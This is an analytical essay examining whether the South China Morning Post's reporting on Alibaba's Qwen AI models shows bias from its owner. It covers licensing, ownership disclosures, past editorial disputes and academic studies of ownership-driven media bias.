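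SCMP's Shen told readers that Qwen3.7-Max was closed only by calling it Alibaba's latest "proprietary" model. The word is accurate, but readers who knew Qwen from the earlier stories might not have realised that they couldn't download this model.

Alibaba then changed course with Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model whose weights it published. It released them on 13 August 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026). In *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, written for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, Lv (2026) called the decision a "strategic pivot" and attributed it to the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies with cheap open models.

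However, the download differed somewhat from the model Alibaba had advertised. It could handle only text, while the version on Alibaba's servers also took images and video. The licence required very large users to give credit, and companies earning more than $50 million a year from services built on the model needed a separate agreement.

The pivot lasted for one flagship model. Three months later, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max with closed weights and promised smaller open versions. In the second paragraph of *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), published in Deccan Chronicle, Bloomberg reported that the model was not open-weight. The Spanish agency EFE called it "cerrado" (closed) in the first sentence of *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026), published in ABC Color.

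SCMP's report led with lower costs and protection against cyberattacks, according to Techkoll's *Alibaba gör Qwen4-Max allmänt tillgänglig med lägre uppgiftskostnad och cyberspärrar* (2026), an AI-written, human-reviewed summary in Swedish. SCMP also described Alibaba as combining safety with a continued push for open source. Techkoll's summary doesn't mention closed weights, but it is too short to show whether SCMP did. If SCMP left them out, that was a serious omission in a story that mentioned open source. EFE also led with cybersecurity.

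SCMP's headline said that Alibaba *says* the model cuts the cost of a task by 60 per cent. The attribution matters because the figure comes from Work360, Alibaba's internal test, and compares Qwen4-Max with Alibaba's previous flagship. The figure is also rounded. Techkoll, citing TechNode, gives a fall from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan, or 58 per cent, while Stan gives $4.43 and $1.67, which is a fall of 62 per cent. Techkoll also cites an outside ranking, by Artificial Analysis, that put Qwen4-Max ninth, behind Claude, GPT and Kimi models.

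### Doubao, Hunyuan and the missing comparison

Judging whether SCMP is easier on Alibaba than on ByteDance or Tencent would require comparing its stories about Qwen with its reports on similar announcements about Doubao and Hunyuan, and there is much too little evidence on those two models to do that.

The limited evidence suggests that SCMP puts Alibaba's releases in the context of its rivals'. In February 2026, Alibaba released a new model just after ByteDance announced Doubao 2.0. According to Invezz's *Alibaba just changed its AI playbook* (2026), SCMP wrote that the industry was bracing for a "monumental week" and covered other Chinese developers alongside Alibaba. SCMP has also asked whether Chinese users would pay for Doubao, a sceptical question but a fair one to ask about almost any chatbot in China, including Qwen.

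The Qwen3.8 story gives a small clue to how SCMP treats other companies' achievements. Feng called Moonshot's Kimi K3 "currently the world's largest open-source AI model" without attributing the claim to Moonshot, but attributed Alibaba's ranking to the company itself. The claim about Kimi K3 is less doubtful, since a parameter count is easier to check than a claim to be second-best. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot, so the two aren't pure rivals. Still, an editor set on promoting Qwen probably wouldn't have wanted a competitor's bigger model in the same article.

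Two announcements from November 2026 allow a direct test of whether SCMP attributes companies' claims consistently. Alibaba announced a 60 per cent saving with Qwen4-Max, and at about the same time Tencent released Hy4 flash (Hy is short for Hunyuan) with costs 95 per cent lower, according to a Techkoll headline. Both companies were claiming large savings for products they sell, so if SCMP wrote "Alibaba says" in its headline for the first story, it should have written "Tencent says" for the second.

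## Does Alibaba's ownership affect the coverage?

SCMP has a conflict of interest whenever it reports on Qwen, because its owner, Alibaba, would benefit from flattering coverage. The same is true of its reporting on Ernie, Doubao and Hunyuan, since bad news about those models could help Alibaba. This gives readers a reason to look for bias but doesn't prove that there is any. There seems to be no public evidence that Alibaba has ever told SCMP how to cover an AI model, though subtler influence is harder to rule out.

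### How an owner could influence a story

| Kind of influence | How it would work | What readers might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Alibaba tells editors to run, change or drop a story | Articles that disappear or change for no good reason; complaints from former staff | The story had real faults |
| Caution | Editors and reporters avoid annoying the owner without anyone asking them to | Bad news that comes late, low down or in gentle words | Ordinary news judgement |
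| A heavier flow of stories | Alibaba announces a lot, and its own newspaper writes most of it up | Many accurate but minor stories based on Alibaba's word | Alibaba is a large AI company that any newspaper would cover often |

Orders would be the most serious of these and probably the easiest to discover, because someone has to give them and journalists tend to talk. Caution is much harder to detect, because an editor who picks the milder of two headlines may not know why.

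The South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud* feed, which lists stories on Alibaba's cloud and AI business, has 29 stories from 24 February to 29 April 2026, and 13 of them name Alibaba in the headline. At least five of the 13 rely mainly on what Alibaba or its chief executive said, including one about booking China Eastern flights through the Qwen app. A newspaper with a different owner might well have skipped that story. Others draw on stock analysts, an outside report on downloads or unnamed sources. A feed about Alibaba will contain many Alibaba stories whoever owns the paper, so these counts are not evidence that ownership adds to the total. Testing that would require comparing the number of stories about the same companies at SCMP and at another outlet, such as Bloomberg.

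### The disclosure line

SCMP tells readers about the conflict of interest in a one-sentence disclosure. For example, an article on 8 April 2026 reported that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, would lead a new technology committee. Its second paragraph described Wu's letter to staff and ended with "Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post."

The line can also come much later. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a think tank at Fudan University in Shanghai, reposted what appears to be an SCMP feature on how China regulates AI. The line comes in the middle of that feature, after a quotation from an executive at Ant, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba. In both articles, the line follows a mention of Alibaba or its affiliate.

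Readers can tell from the ownership disclosure that they may want to discount the coverage, but not by how much. The disclosure also has no effect on which stories editors choose or turn down. A newspaper could print it in every article about Qwen and still never assign a reporter to look into Qwen's failures.

It is unclear whether SCMP also prints the disclosure that Alibaba owns it in stories about Alibaba's rivals. The opening of its March 2026 report on Tencent's new data centres in Germany doesn't include the disclosure, but this is weak evidence. The feed cuts articles off after two or three paragraphs, and the disclosure is also missing from the openings of 12 of the 13 stories with Alibaba in the headline. If SCMP adds it only where Alibaba comes up, a story that damages Baidu and never mentions Alibaba would carry no warning, although the conflict of interest is just as real.

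SCMP may also use Qwen. PulseAugur's *Alibaba's Qwen3 aids SCMP translation of China-US diplomacy views* reproduces a note from SCMP Plus, the paper's premium service, on an English version of a Chinese document. According to the note, Qwen3 translated the document, an SCMP journalist "checked and tweaked" the result, and Alibaba owns the SCMP. PulseAugur is a news aggregator that writes its summaries with AI, so this evidence is second-hand and needs confirming on SCMP's own page. If the note is genuine, it is a good example of disclosure because it mentions the model, the human check and the owner. It would also mean the newsroom relies on a product it reports on.

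### What the owner promised and what it wanted

Joseph Tsai's 2015 letter to readers promised that editors would make day-to-day decisions in the newsroom, "not in the corporate boardroom". SCMP made a similar commitment when about ten people protested outside its office against the sale. Siu covered the protest for SCMP in *Alibaba dismisses claims over press freedom arising from SCMP purchase* and quoted an Alibaba spokesman: "We will let our readers decide." One protester, Sally Tang Mei-ching, predicted that the paper would censor itself to stay online in mainland China, but mainland censors block the site anyway.

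Tsai also wanted coverage of China to change. *Yes, Alibaba's Newspaper Deal Was Political* (Cendrowski, 2015) quotes an interview with SCMP's executive editor in which Tsai complained that Western news organisations saw everything in China in terms of it being a communist state. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, similarly told SCMP's staff that "most of the things are not correct" in foreigners' understanding of China, and asked for deeper, broader and more correct coverage, according to a 2016 NPR report on the website of WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston.

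An owner with these views may still leave editors alone, but Tsai's promise covered only "day-to-day" decisions, so the owner could still choose editors who already agree with him. The word "objective" in Tsai's letter also worried critics. In a discussion on the website ChinaFile, Allen-Ebrahimian and Wertime called it "a bit of a dog whistle", because Chinese officials use it to ask for favourable reporting. David Bandurski, who studies Chinese media, noted that Tsai had complained about how much negative coverage other news organisations gave Alibaba, but hadn't called that coverage inaccurate.

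### The disputes of 2017 and 2021

Critics cite two main examples of SCMP dropping work under Alibaba's ownership. The first was a July 2017 column by Shirley Yam about an investor in the parent company of Hong Kong's Peninsula Hotel. Yam traced reports linking the investor to Li Zhanshu, a senior official close to President Xi Jinping. SCMP removed the column about two days later, apologised, and told readers that it contained "multiple unverifiable insinuations".

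Coconuts (2017) reported that some Hong Kong journalists accused the paper of self-censorship. Coconuts itself found the column convincing but "by no means ironclad". The journalist Mike Forsythe thought SCMP must have been under huge pressure, but also that the story "was not nailed shut". Editors do withdraw weak articles, although they usually find the weaknesses before publication.

The 2021 case is harder to explain as ordinary editing. SCMP reporters spent about three months on a series about birth control in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Official data showed that sterilisations and the use of birth control devices fell nationally after the one-child policy ended, but not in Xinjiang. Peter Langan, a senior editor on the China desk, said a more senior editor kept raising the same objections until it was clear the series would never run. Two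 reporters resigned and Langan left in 2022.

SCMP told Hong Kong Free Press that the stories "did not pass our editorial verification process and publishing standards". Hong Kong Free Press obtained the drafts, which used three decades of government figures and included conflicts in the statistics and disagreements among experts. That makes SCMP's explanation less convincing, but Langan didn't blame Alibaba. He said that "SCMP is not the problem" and that only the editor who refused to publish the stories could explain the decision.

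Both disputes were about politics, not Alibaba's products, and it isn't clear that ownership caused them. Wang Feng, a former digital editor, told NPR that an earlier editor-in-chief had killed or softened stories at least once a week. That editor left a month before Alibaba announced the purchase. By 2021 Hong Kong also had a national security law, which police had used to raid newsrooms and arrest senior journalists. These cases are therefore decent evidence of political caution at SCMP but weak evidence about its coverage of Qwen. They would be more relevant to a story about both politics and Alibaba.

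### What research on other newspapers found

Ru, Xie and Xue (2020) gave Alibaba's purchase of the SCMP as one reason for their study, *Common Business Group Affiliation and Media Bias*, but their data come from mainland newspapers. They identified business groups that held shares in both a newspaper's commercial arm and listed companies, then compared how that newspaper and unconnected newspapers of the same type in the same city wrote about the same company. The sample had more than 100,000 articles from 2005 to 2016.

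Software counted the positive sentences (P) and negative sentences (N) in each article, and the researchers calculated its tone as:

(P − N) / (P + N + 1)

Connected newspapers were about 14.4 per cent more positive than unconnected newspapers writing about the same company. The difference is roughly 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too small to notice in a single article. It is about the effect of adding one positive sentence to an article with ten positive and five negative ones.

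The bias was larger when companies had bad news. In the week after disappointing earnings, the gap in tone was about 0.16, while after good earnings there was no significant gap. Connected newspapers also published more positive articles about their affiliated companies and described bad news more favorably, but they published no fewer negative articles.

Ru and colleagues found evidence that suggests connected newspapers were more positive because of bias, not better information. Better information should have made their tone match the movement of a company's shares more closely than other newspapers' tone did, but it matched less closely. Newspapers also became more positive about a company after the connection began, so the difference wasn't just that some newspapers are more positive in general.

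The effect might be larger at SCMP, because the bias was stronger where the business group owned more of the newspaper's commercial arm, and Alibaba owns all of SCMP. But the mainland newspapers, unlike SCMP, are all state-owned, and many were short of money and needed outside investors. SCMP's readers are mostly abroad and can easily compare it with Reuters or Bloomberg, so obvious bias would damage its credibility. Ru and colleagues also cite a study by DellaVigna and Hermle that found no bias in how News Corporation's outlets reviewed films made by their parent company. A report on an owner's chatbot is probably more like a review of an owner's film than like an article about company earnings.

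Comparing SCMP with other outlets is an imperfect test, because owning media may also win a company better treatment from outlets it doesn't own. Yu, Guo and Faff (2025) studied how eight national financial newspapers in China covered companies that owned stakes in other, smaller media businesses (*The Spillover Effect of Media Ownership on Mainstream Media Discourse*). In 22,868 yearly observations of companies from 2005 to 2017, those with media stakes got 8.1 per cent more coverage. The tone was also more positive, by 31.6 per cent on one measure and 11.7 per cent on another, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

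Yu and colleagues think companies use their media businesses to build relationships with other newsrooms. They mention Alibaba as an example of a company with many media holdings, but they studied only companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and Alibaba is listed in neither. If the finding applies to Alibaba, mainland newspapers may also cover it favorably. An SCMP article could then look neutral compared with theirs when both are slightly too favorable, so international news agencies are a safer comparison.

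Only one of these studies looks inside SCMP, and its subject is technology and work culture rather than coverage. For *A tech takeover*, Shum (2022) interviewed employees and found that in the four years after the purchase, the newsroom had become more like a Silicon Valley start-up but had adopted little of Alibaba's work culture. This is mild evidence against close daily control by Alibaba. It is little help in judging whether reporters are cautious, because they could be wary of offending their owner without adopting its work culture.

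None of these studies measures how SCMP covers Alibaba's AI, and no other study seems to. But Ru and colleagues' results suggest looking at how the newspaper words bad news.

### Bad news about Alibaba's AI

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The memo also alleged that Alibaba passed on customers' data, including payment records. The Financial Times couldn't verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "completely false", according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025).

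Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) connected the allegation with Alibaba's efforts to compete in AI globally, though the allegation wasn't specifically about Qwen. The Standard, another Hong Kong newspaper, put the accusation in its headline, *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US, FT reports*.

The memo's accusation against Alibaba would be a good test of SCMP's fairness, because the paper had published its own story linking Baidu's Ernie to the military less than two years earlier. A fair-minded newspaper would give an accusation against its owner similar prominence. However, it isn't clear whether or how SCMP reported the memo, so the case isn't evidence either way.

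The departure of Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen project since 2022, provides more evidence. Lin announced it on social media on 4 March 2026, two days after the team released new models. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users), also left.

Other outlets treated the resignation of Alibaba's Qwen head as plainly bad news. Caixin Global ran *Alibaba's AI model chief resigns* (2026), and The Standard ran *Alibaba's Qwen AI division head becomes latest exec to leave this year*. The bluntest headline was Yicai's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026). SCMP's story in the Alibaba Cloud feed was headlined "Alibaba recruits Google DeepMind contributor to join Qwen AI team, sources say".

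| Outlet | Hong Kong time, 4 March | Main news in the headline | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Standard | Not given | Lin's exit | Shares down 4 per cent that afternoon, against 2.8 per cent for the market; no comment from Alibaba |
| Zhang, Yicai | Not given | Lin's exit, the third that year | Lin's own post; no successor named |
| Caixin Global | 7.11pm | Lin's resignation | A timeline of departures going back to 2024 |
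| South China Morning Post | 10.36pm | A new recruit | Two sources on who would replace Yu |

SCMP's headline focused on the new recruit rather than the two departures. The first sentence mentioned that Lin had left, but as part of "an internal restructuring", which sounds more orderly than a resignation on social media. This framing is consistent with SCMP being cautious about its owner. But SCMP may have reported the resignation earlier that day in a story outside this feed, in which case the new recruit was a natural follow-up. The story was also well sourced, since two people confirmed to SCMP's reporter something Alibaba hadn't announced.

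The recruit, former Google researcher Zhou Hao, may already have been working at Alibaba, though. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* (2026), a Qwen insider told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that Zhou had joined the company in January. If so, SCMP's headline made an internal transfer sound like a new hire.

Yicai followed up two days later with a less comfortable explanation for Lin's exit. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, cited a source who blamed Alibaba's practice of setting teams to compete on the same project. Yicai published this criticism even though it, too, has a financial tie to Alibaba. It belongs to the China Business News group, in which Ru and colleagues list Alibaba as an investor.

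SCMP does report other unwelcome news about its owner. On 19 March 2026 it ran the headline "Alibaba aims for US$100b annual revenue from cloud, AI business despite missing estimates", which puts the good news before the bad. Web addresses often preserve an earlier headline, and this article's address mentions the profit miss and Alibaba's chip production but not the revenue target. Editors may therefore have changed the headline to lead with the target, a small shift of the kind Ru and colleagues found after poor earnings. But newspapers often rewrite headlines to attract readers, and US$100 billion is an eye-catching number.

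Two weeks later, SCMP reported that Alibaba Cloud and other Chinese companies were keeping some of their latest models closed to make more money from them. The article named Alibaba first, and the headline described a "pivot toward proprietary models". SCMP had often praised Alibaba for its openness, so the report was awkward for the company.
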